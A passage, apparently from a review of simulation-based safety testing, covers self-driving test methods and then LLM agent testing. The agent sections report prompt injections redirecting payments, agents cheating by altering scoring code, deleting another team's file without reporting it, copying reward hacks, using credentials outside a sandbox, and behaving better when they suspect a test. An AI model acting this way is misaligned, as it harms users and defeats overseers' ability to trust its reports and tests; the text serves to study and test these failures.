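Engineers can avoid some modelling errors by replacing parts of the simulation with real equipment. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the car's actual computer receives simulated sensor data, so its processing delays are real. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives images of a virtual road. *Mixed reality* keeps the real camera images and adds virtual objects to them, much as Feng and colleagues added virtual traffic to a real car's view. In the 2026 survey, 56 of the 179 studies that tried to narrow the gap used some real equipment.

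The 2025 study of the small car compared these options on the same courses. One driving program was a neural network, trained on real drives, that steered from camera images. The other detected obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path around them. Both passed every test on an easy course. The table shows the share of failed runs on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room.

| Program and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
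|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laser, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the simulation predicted failures by the camera program that didn't occur in the real world, and it missed real failures by the laser program. In the unfamiliar room, it missed real failures by the camera program too. Engineers therefore couldn't correct the simulation's results with a general rule, such as assuming that reality is always a little harder.

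To find the cause of the laser program's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The real sensor's errors had caused the failures, and the simulated sensor had been too accurate to reproduce them. This also explains why using a real car with simulated sensors helped less than mixed reality, even though it removed nearly all the errors in the car's motion.

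The evidence comes from a toy-sized car, a few courses and at most eight runs per entry. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. Mixed reality requires a physical car, a track and a precise tracking system, and it can't run faster than real time. The researchers propose using it to replay critical failures that a search has found in simulation.

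### Reconstructed and learned simulators

Developers can reconstruct a street from a recorded drive instead of modelling it by hand. *Neural rendering* fits a three-dimensional model of the scene to the recorded images and produces new images from positions the camera was never in. The survey lists 28 studies that reconstruct scenes or traffic from recordings, crash evidence or maps. Another 41 use generative methods to create or alter what the car senses, and of these, 6 use neural rendering and 14 use diffusion models.

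In the experiment by Cao and colleagues described earlier, rendered images of the same scenes made the driving model's map noticeably worse but hardly changed its planning score. Rendered images may therefore be good enough for comparing planners' average performance, but a search is meant to find individual scenarios in which a worse map changes the plan.

A search also moves the car off the recorded route, to positions where the reconstruction is based on less data. If a van hid part of the pavement throughout the recording, the reconstruction of that part is a guess. The recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre, so the simulator needs a separate model of traffic.

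A *learned world model*, a neural network trained on recorded drives, replaces even more of the simulator. It predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's steering and braking. Developers don't have to program the physics or the pedestrians' behaviour, and the images can look very realistic. But the network has no separate record of where each object is unless its developers add one, which makes it harder to compute a distance for the specification.

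In 2025, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco warned that generative rendering still produced artefacts and hallucinations, took extra computing time and did not correct errors in the car's motion. In a safety test, a hallucination can create or remove a failure. If a pedestrian appears in the middle of the road from one image to the next, the car will hit someone who could not have been there. If a pedestrian fades away just before the impact, the simulator records a safe run. Recorded drives contain few crashes, so a network trained on them has little data on the last moments before one.

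Falsification selects for low scores, whatever their cause, so false failures, which occur only in simulation, become more common among the results. Suppose the real car would fail in one in 10,000 scenarios and the simulator reproduces all of these failures, but it also produces a false failure in one in 1,000. Random sampling would then return ten false failures for every real one. A guided search could return an even higher proportion if it learns to favor situations that the simulator models poorly.

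Realistic images are not enough to show that a failure in simulation would also occur in the real world. According to the survey, better image quality may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change whether the car passes or fails a test when it is close to its braking limit. A network can also respond differently to real and synthetic images that look alike to a person. Only 3 of the 235 studies reported measurements of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together.

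### Checking with paired runs

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. Researchers should report all four combinations of pass and fail, because a single agreement rate can hide missed failures, as it did for SimFusion. They should also report scenarios near the pass/fail boundary separately from routine ones.

Paired runs can also correct an estimated failure rate. The survey cites Sim2Val, a method that uses *control variates*. In its basic form, the corrected estimate is

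real rate in the pairs + β × (simulated rate in a large sample − simulated rate in the pairs)

Suppose testers run 50 randomly chosen scenarios both on a track and in simulation. The car fails in 10% of them on the track and 14% in simulation. It fails in 8% of 10,000 further simulations, which suggests that the 50 scenarios were harder than usual. With β = 0.5, the corrected estimate of the failure rate on the track is 10 + 0.5 × (8 − 14) = 7%.

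The benefit depends on the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. With a large number of simulations and the best choice of β, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original value. Testers would otherwise need almost three times as many track runs for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls by only 4%.

The pairs must be a random sample of the situations to which the estimate applies. The seven GoMentum cases weren't a random sample, so they can't provide such a correction. A correction based on dry roads also can't be used for wet ones. Results from official tests are limited in a similar way. Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests requires checks against physical tests, but it lets simulations assume perfect perception, so a pass doesn't show that the car's cameras would have detected a pedestrian.

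## From a failing scenario to its cause and a repair

A counterexample shows that the complete system violated its specification, but engineers still have to find out which part to change. Researchers have studied this step far less than the search for failures. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,000 search results covering 2015 to early 2025 and found only 15 papers on debugging these systems.

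### Reproducing, simplifying and grouping failures

Because the same simulation can give different results, engineers have to repeat a failing scenario several times, both to reproduce the failure and to check a repair. If a car hits a pedestrian in 20% of runs, engineers need 14 runs without a collision after a repair, because the unrepaired car would have a greater than 5% chance of passing any smaller number. Saving the software's internal state at the moment of failure makes the failure easier to reproduce. Shaw and colleagues describe a 2016 method that lets developers load the saved state and step through only the critical moments.

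The next step is to remove everything from the scenario that isn't needed to reproduce the failure. *Delta debugging* does this by repeating a failing test with parts left out. If a car crashes among eight other vehicles, testers could first remove four. If the car still crashes, they continue with the remaining four. If it doesn't, they put the vehicles back and try removing a different or smaller group. They stop when removing any single vehicle prevents the crash. They also have to check that the crash is still the same one, because removing one vehicle can change what the others do. The remaining vehicles triggered the failure, but the fault may still be in the car's planner.

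A long search can return hundreds of counterexamples with only a few causes, as SafePlanner's did, so engineers look for features the failures share. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, analysed an error table of 500 pictures that a car detector had got wrong. Thirteen of the pictures showed a forest road with a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

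The count alone doesn't support this conclusion, because white cars on forest roads may have been common among all the pictures. Engineers have to compare failing cases with passing ones. The paper's other method, principal component analysis, has the same weakness. It finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most, but if the detector fails at every brightness, brightness will vary a lot among the failures even though it has no effect. The paper explains this but then concludes from its own results that the detector is sensitive to the features that vary most.

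### Replay and substitution

Engineers can look for the cause of a failure by replaying a recorded run and examining what each component did. Fremont and colleagues did this for the six unsafe runs in their track study, using a program that displays what Apollo detected, predicted and planned.

| Track run | Probable cause | What Apollo did |
|---|---|---|
| F1, run 1 (the collision) | perception | did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second |
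| F2, run 1 | prediction | expected the pedestrian to walk around the car |
| F1, run 2; F2, runs 3 and 4; M3, run 1 | planning | switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking |

Scenario F1 failed in one run because of perception and in another because of planning, so engineers who repaired only the perception fault would still have an unsafe car. Fremont and colleagues call these causes hypotheses. A replay shows that an error came before the violation, but not whether the car would have been safe without it.

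*Substitution* tests this directly by replacing one component's output with the correct output and running the scenario again. If the failure disappears, that component's errors were necessary for it. Compositional falsification does this for perception with its perfect stand-in. Substitution is harder for prediction because other road users may react to the car, so what they do next depends on what the car does. A planner has no single correct output, so engineers need a reference planner to compare it with.

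Substituting one component at a time can also mislead. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a parked van and must stop at least 2 m away. The planner should brake at 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 25 m, but it brakes at only 6 m/s², so the car takes 33.3 m to stop. The neural network also detects the van half a second late, so the car travels another 10 m before braking. The table shows the gap that remains if the van comes into view at 40 m or at 30 m.

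| Detection | Braking | Van at 40 m | Van at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 8 m/s² | 15 m | 5 m |
| late | 8 m/s² | 5 m | crash |
| on time | 6 m/s² | 6.7 m | crash |
| late | 6 m/s² | crash | crash |

At 40 m, the car crashes only if both components make their errors. Correcting either one prevents the crash, so an engineer who tries replacing only one component will blame that one. At 30 m, either error alone is enough to cause a crash. The car still crashes if only one is corrected, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the replaced component wasn't at fault.

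Running all four combinations reveals both situations, although five components would require 32. Which component to repair still depends on what the design required of each. For example, if the designers had allowed the network half a second to detect an obstacle, the planner is at fault.

### Automatic diagnosis

ROCAS, a 2024 tool described by Shaw and colleagues, automates such experiments. It reruns an accident with changes to the scenario and the software, and looks for the component whose output first departs from a reference run. It needs a scenario that a simulator can replay. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software for autonomous heavy vehicles, uses only the incident recording. This avoids reconstructing the scene, but without a rerun nobody can check whether removing the suspected cause prevents the failure.

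*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, a program that traces failures down to the source code. In an example from Apollo, a car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle despite having enough space. One wrong condition in more than 29,000 lines of code had made the prediction software predict that the other vehicle would get in the way, although the failure looked like a planning fault.

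HINT uses an STL formula to find when the violation happened, and gives language models a description of the scene and the outputs of every component. They propose faulty components and check whether each one's output makes sense given its inputs. For the component they select, one language model works out from the design documents what each part of the code should do, without seeing the code. Another works out what the code does, without seeing the documents. HINT then scores the mismatch:

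S = p₀ + (V − p₀) · R_g · R_c

V is the size of the worst mismatch, p₀ is 1 divided by the number of candidate parts, and R_g and R_c measure the reliability of the evidence from the documents and the code, respectively. With ten candidates, a mismatch of 0.8 and both reliabilities at 0.9, the score is 0.67. With both reliabilities at 0.5, the score is 0.275, which is below HINT's threshold of 0.3, so HINT discards the candidate.

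Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on nine real Apollo bugs. It identified the right component for eight of them. For seven, its first five suggestions included the faulty class (a unit of code containing several functions). With only nine bugs, the true success rate for finding the class could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. When both programs were given the right component, HINT's first ten suggestions included the faulty function for eight bugs, compared with three for the general coding agent Claude Code. But on 63 faults that the researchers had inserted, Claude Code's first suggestion was the right class more often (57% of cases, compared with 46% for HINT). All the failures appeared within five seconds of the faulty behaviour, so the results don't cover failures that take longer to appear.

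An end-to-end driving model has no separate components to compare. *CorrectAD* (2025) instead uses a language model to attribute a collision to the foreground, the background or the weather, based on the views from six cameras and the planned path. This attribution is a hypothesis about the scene, which engineers can test by changing the suspected factor and repeating the run.

### Redesigning an aircraft taxiing system

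*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) goes through all these steps with TaxiNet, the Boeing network described earlier. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the runway's centre line. Many tests started up to 8 m away, so for those the researchers instead required the aircraft to get within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

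They varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Plots of the results showed three problems. The aircraft consistently strayed in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also steered erratically on clear afternoons, although the images were bright.

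The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moves across the camera image on clear afternoons. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations, they fixed the weather and the position, varied only the time of day, and ran the simulations with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows. They also repeated the failing runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so none of these failures would have happened without the network's errors.

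They retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each as large as the original set.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread samples (Halton sequence) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Half from around the intersection, 35% from the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images, which also removed the dependence on the time of day and the clouds. The version retrained with emphasis on the intersection kept the aircraft on the runway there, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line. That version also performed worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet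 was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. The researchers took the version with an 82% success rate, added 20% more images, and trained it further. The success rate rose to 85% when the new images were random, stayed at 82% when they came from the conditions in which a cross-entropy search had found the most failures, and fell to 73% when they were all of the intersection.

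### Training on counterexamples

Dreossi and colleagues had similar trouble with the cow detector in their simulated braking system. They added images it had misclassified to its training data, and the retrained networks labelled about 92% of the validation images correctly. In the simulator, the car still hit the obstacle in the difficult positions, but at a lower speed, apparently because it detected the obstacle and braked earlier.

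They also tried a training rule that tolerates errors made with low confidence. Under the strict form of the rule, the network correctly classified 11% of the counterexamples and 69% of the original test images. With some tolerance, it correctly classified 89% of the counterexamples but only 50% of the original images, which is what guessing between "cow" and "no cow" would achieve if half the images contained cows. A network that nearly always gave the same answer could produce such figures, so the 89% is not good evidence of an improvement. The paper calls the result very preliminary.

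The data augmentation study had better results, although it tested a car detector on still images rather than a complete system. On ordinary test images, the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of cars it detected) were both about 98%. The researchers then generated images the detector got wrong, added 750 to its 1,500 training images, and kept others for testing. The table shows precision and recall on failures from two of the search methods.

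| Images added | Failures found at random | Failures found by the cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 74% | 37%, 49% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69%, 81% | 39%, 51% |
| Failures found at random | 76%, 87% | 59%, 72% |
| Failures found with a Halton sequence | 79%, 87% | 56%, 67% |
| Failures found by the cross-entropy method | 78%, 78% | 61%, 70% |

When the researchers focused the search on car models, backgrounds and other features that recurred in the error table, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 of these images gave about the same accuracy as retraining on 750 random failures.

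### Whether a repair works outside the search

Retraining on failures from a search may only teach the network to handle the scenarios one search method tends to find, or the images one simulator produces. Engineers can check for the first problem by testing the retrained network on failures found by another method. In the table, training on random failures raised precision on the cross-entropy failures from 37% to 59%, almost as much as training on the cross-entropy method's own failures, so the improvement was not specific to one method.

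The failures held back for testing should differ from the training failures in cause as well as in detail. If engineers find 100 failures due to afternoon shadows, train on 50 and test on the other 50, they learn only whether the network can now handle shadows. It would be better to hold back a whole group, such as the failures at the intersection.

All the test failures in the table came from the original detector, so finding new faults that retraining introduced requires a new search on the retrained version. Dreossi and colleagues alternated random search and retraining. Finding enough failures took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. If each round collected the same number of images at the same speed, failures were less than a quarter as common in the third round as in the first. Random sampling seldom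 finds rare failures, so engineers should follow it with a search that uses a different method. They should also repeat scenarios the old version passed, since retraining can make the system worse elsewhere, as it did on parts of the runway.

None of this shows whether either network has adapted to its simulator, because one program generated all the training and test images for the detector, and another generated all those for TaxiNet. Only tests on real images or images from a different simulator could show that.

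Shaw and colleagues warn that automatic repairs to program code can also become too specialised to the test scenarios and cause new faults in others. They describe a 2020 method that automatically changes the rules for combining a car's driving functions until the failing scenarios pass. *AgentMoT* (2026) presents a driving system that can choose between several ways of generating actions and can also use programmed skills. Its developers sort failures by whether the fault was in the actions, the choice of how to generate them, an agent's decision or a skill. A coding agent then repairs faulty skills, and the developers review the changes before collecting new runs. The complete system drove 90% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an infraction, but this figure doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

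### Turning failures into warnings

Engineers can also use failures they haven't repaired to train a runtime monitor. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains one on simulated runs of Apollo to predict whether the car will collide within three seconds. The monitor uses the outputs of perception, prediction, planning and control over the last ten time steps. Each prediction takes about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

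They then searched for scenarios in which the monitor was wrong, whether or not the car crashed. A scenario's score is the average difference between the predicted risk and the truth, which is 1 in the last three seconds before a collision and 0 otherwise. Just before a crash, a predicted risk of 0.9 gives an error of only 0.1, while a predicted risk of 0.2 gives an error of 0.8, so the search tends to move away from crashes that the monitor already predicts. The researchers retrained the monitor after every ten new simulations, five times in all.

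The table shows the share of dangerous moments that each monitor detected when set to raise false alarms in about 5% of safe moments. SelfOracle, an older monitor, looks for unusual camera images.

| Monitor | Motorway cut-in | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-sensitive safety rules | 32% | 27% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% |
| EvoEye before the search | 47% | 76% |
| EvoEye with randomly chosen new scenarios | 51% | 75% |
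| EvoEye after the search | 54% | 78% |

EvoEye clearly outperforms older monitors, but the benefit of the search is less certain. Before the search, its result for cut-ins varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, more than the 7 points it gained afterwards. The gain was larger on crashes the first version had missed, where the F1 score for cut-ins rose from 0.37 to 0.52. Adding random scenarios instead raised it to 0.41.

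When EvoEye issued a sustained warning before a crash, it did so 2.3 to 2.5 seconds ahead on average, even before the search. Cheng and colleagues say that a three-second horizon doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene. Because dangerous moments are rare, about three quarters of the moments that the final monitor flagged in the cut-in scenario were false alarms. The test runs also came from the same simulator and the same two types of scenario as the training runs, so the monitor needs the same independent checks as a retrained network.

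EvoEye depends on outputs from separate components, which many end-to-end models don't provide. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) proposes a different warning signal for these models. The method estimates how strongly the planned path depends on each camera and each part of an image, then uses signs of over-reliance on a few of them to predict path errors and collisions.

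## Testing software agents built on language models

A *software agent* can act as well as write text, unlike a simple chatbot, because a program around its language model carries out some of the model's output as commands. If the model writes a command to open a file or send money, the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent therefore works in a closed loop, as a self-driving car does, and testers can search for situations in which it violates a specification.

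| Part | Emergency brake | Agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | network that labels images | language model |
| System under test | camera, network, controller and car | model with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions |
| Environment | road, light, vehicle in front | emails, files, web pages, users, other agents |
| Trace | positions and speeds over time | sequence of messages, commands and results |
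| Specification | stay at least 2 m from the obstacle | make no payment without confirmation |

### A payment without confirmation

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a printer's invoice for £480. The agent reads the invoice and asks whether it should send £480 to account A, and the user agrees. Before paying, the agent opens a second email, which states that the printer now uses account B. The agent sends the money to account B and tells the user that it has paid the invoice.

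In linear temporal logic, the specification could read

G (pay(r, a) → O confirm(r, a))

Here r is the recipient's account, a is the amount, G means "at every step", and O means "at some earlier step". The run is a counterexample because the user confirmed account A, not account B. It would have satisfied a looser formula that required only some confirmation before any payment. An agent could still satisfy the stricter formula while paying the same £480 twice after a single confirmation.

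If a fraudster wrote the second email, it is a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker places where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does.

Testing the model alone in a chat is a component test. Testers might ask the model whether it would pay an invoice to an unconfirmed account, and score the reply. A model that answers correctly may still follow an email requesting such a payment when it reads one during a long task. Harmful text, such as advice to pay a fraudster, does damage only if somebody acts on it, whereas a harmful command moves the money as soon as the program runs it. The model can issue that command while its messages to the user remain polite and harmless. It can also report a payment without having sent the command, which leaves the account unchanged.

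Permissions can make the same error harmless. If the bank shows the user the account number and asks them to approve every transfer on a phone, the model's command sends no money to account B unless the user approves it. This protects the user from the model's mistake, much as the radar protected the car from the network's mistakes at short range. The same model can therefore be safe in one product and unsafe in another.

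### Detecting a violation

The simplest method is to inspect the environment after the run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a set of tools and a written policy, and used a language model to play the customers. A program then compared the database at the end of each conversation with the correct final state. For the invoice, such a check would detect that £480 had gone to the wrong account. But it would pass an agent that paid account A without asking, because the money ended up in the right place. It would also miss an agent that disclosed a confidential file to a stranger, unless the check covered outgoing messages.

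A rule over the sequence of actions, like the formula above, catches the missing confirmation, but it covers only actions that appear in both the log and the formula. An agent with access to a command line could write a short script that contacts the bank directly, and a rule about the "pay" command would not cover it. Someone also has to define what counts as a confirmation. If the user replies "fine, but check the total first", a program that looks for the word "fine" will wrongly treat the reply as a confirmation.

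A second language model can act as a judge, reading the trace and deciding whether the reply was a confirmation, but such judges are weak on long traces. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang 杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of such judges by researchers at Meta. They collected 169 runs of research agents that contained cheating, such as changing the scoring code or reading the test data. The agents had cheated on their own in 41 of the runs, and the researchers had inserted the cheating in the rest. A run contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them was a cheat. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 0.65, and all but one of the others scored below 0.53. The judges had to identify the exact command, so they might do better if they only had to decide whether a run contained cheating.

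An agent's explanations can also mislead readers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes checking runs of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the model claimed to have used differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

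*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a judge. The results are reliable for the planted cheats, but an agent may find others.

### Searching without a margin

If the agent makes no unconfirmed payment, the run passes, but no measure like the robustness value shows how close it came to failing. Testers therefore need another way to guide the search.

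An agent often behaves differently from run to run, so one option is to repeat each scenario and use the share of runs that fail to guide the search. Suppose one wording of the fraudulent email succeeds in 2 of 20 runs and another in 6 of 20. The search would continue from the second. But the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 12, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing just these two emails also takes 40 runs. If an email never succeeds, repeating it gives the search no direction.

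Testers can also count how many steps the agent took towards the failure. An agent that opens the email has taken one step, one that prepares a transfer to account B has taken two, and one that sends the money has taken three. If testers have access to the model's internal probabilities, they can use a finer measure, the probability that the model would write the harmful command. A change to the email that raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.01 is progress even if both runs pass. Companies that sell access to a model often don't disclose these probabilities.

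The remaining option is to use another language model to choose the next test from the trace, much as LLM-Falsifier does for physical systems. The second model might infer that the agent requested confirmation because the new account was in a foreign country, and rewrite the email with a local one. This search doesn't need a numerical score to minimise, but it depends on how well the second model interprets the agent's behaviour.

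Repeated runs help in judging an agent as well as in finding violations. Yao and colleagues measured pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The leading agents of 2024, including one based on GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on customer service tasks for a shop was below 25%. Current agents are much more capable, but pass^k is still useful because a single failure can be expensive. If an agent has a 99% chance of asking for the required confirmation before each payment, independently each time, it has only a 37% chance of making 100 payments without a violation.

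### From fixed attacks to automated auditors

Realistic tools take a lot of work to build, which was a problem for early tests. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model emulated the tools by making up their results. A second version of the emulator chose results likely to lead the agent into a failure, and another model judged the trace. The benchmark had 144 test cases, and the safest agent of the time failed in 23.9% of them. Human reviewers considered 68.8% of the failures realistic, so nearly a third may have been false alarms.

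*AgentDojo* (2024) went back to programmed tools, which keep track of emails, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. It contained 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each of which combined an ordinary task with a hidden attack. For example, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the calendar to an outsider. A program then checks whether the calendar left the system. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which tries automatically generated attacks in this environment, reports that AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the task when asked directly, its failure to carry out the attack is little evidence that it is secure.

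An agent could pass such tests by ignoring every instruction it finds in an email or on a web page, including useful ones. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes both attacks and helpful instructions from third parties, and has longer tasks in which the agent must revise its plan. Testers who use these benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes the user's task. Other work varies the simulated user. Customers in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also show emotions, and its tasks need 6.5 tool calls on average, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench.

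Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates more of the search. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an agent that discovers fraud while sorting a company's files. An "auditor" model then plays the users and the tools over many turns, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. The researcher's description resembles an abstract scenario, and each conversation is a concrete one. Anthropic first tested Petri with 111 descriptions on 14 models and found cases of deception, undermining oversight and helping users cause harm. Anthropic estimates that a researcher can try a new idea with only minutes of hands-on work. It has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

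Petri has no model of how likely different conversations are in normal use, so the share of its conversations that go wrong isn't a failure rate. The auditor can also respond to what the tested model does, so conversations that start from the same description may differ between two models, which makes the models harder to compare.

A fixed set of tests is better for comparisons. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes results on 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker's test of cheating has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still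 using and didn't report it. A test that checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst model in the test, in 62.8%. The gap between the two GPT-6.2 models is too small to mean much. Like Petri's results, these percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary work. Five clean repeats of one scenario are also weak evidence about that scenario, because by the formula for clean results they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

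Besides using fixed tests, Gray Swan has held 19 public contests since September 2024 in which people try to break models, and it uses their attacks in its benchmarks. In the November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents. The system under test is then the whole team, and a test of one agent is a component test. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on writing a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team consisted of a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers that couldn't message each other. All nine used the same model.

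The program had to meet two goals, catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. Treating 27 and sending the other 73 home costs an average of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The researchers deliberately set incompatible goals and measured which one each program failed to meet.

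This requirement, unlike a rule about payments, has a graded score, the share of sepsis cases caught. The second task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' average score was than that of a single agent with the same model. Each result comes from about 30 runs.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
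| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testers therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent or from its behaviour on another task.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed a problem outside their own part tended to leave it to others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted statistically for the three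 behaviours. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control the agents' behaviour. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the difference.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This raised the teams' sepsis score by 32 points. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

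Agents can also copy bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

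A test that starts with an empty record would miss most of this. Testers can treat the shared record as a scenario parameter and vary what earlier agents have written in it.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model can conclude from odd details that it is in a test, and then behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. A car's software may react to unrealistic images, but it doesn't reason about why it is in a simulator.

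*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's November 2026 tests of its newest model. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. But its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested than that of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

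A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't always visible in what it writes, as Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 noted in June, so Anthropic also examines activity inside the model. By this measure, suspicion influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox test, at 3.3%, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5.

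One way to measure the effect is to run the same scenario with and without a hint that it is a test. Peralice took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and use the hint that seemed most likely to have an effect.

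Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 43% of runs. The measured rate would be 0.43 × 7 + 0.57 × 34 ≈ 22%, about a third lower than the 34% rate in real use. More runs would not correct this error, but a more realistic environment would reduce it. However, realism also makes the second difficulty dangerous.

### When a test reaches real systems

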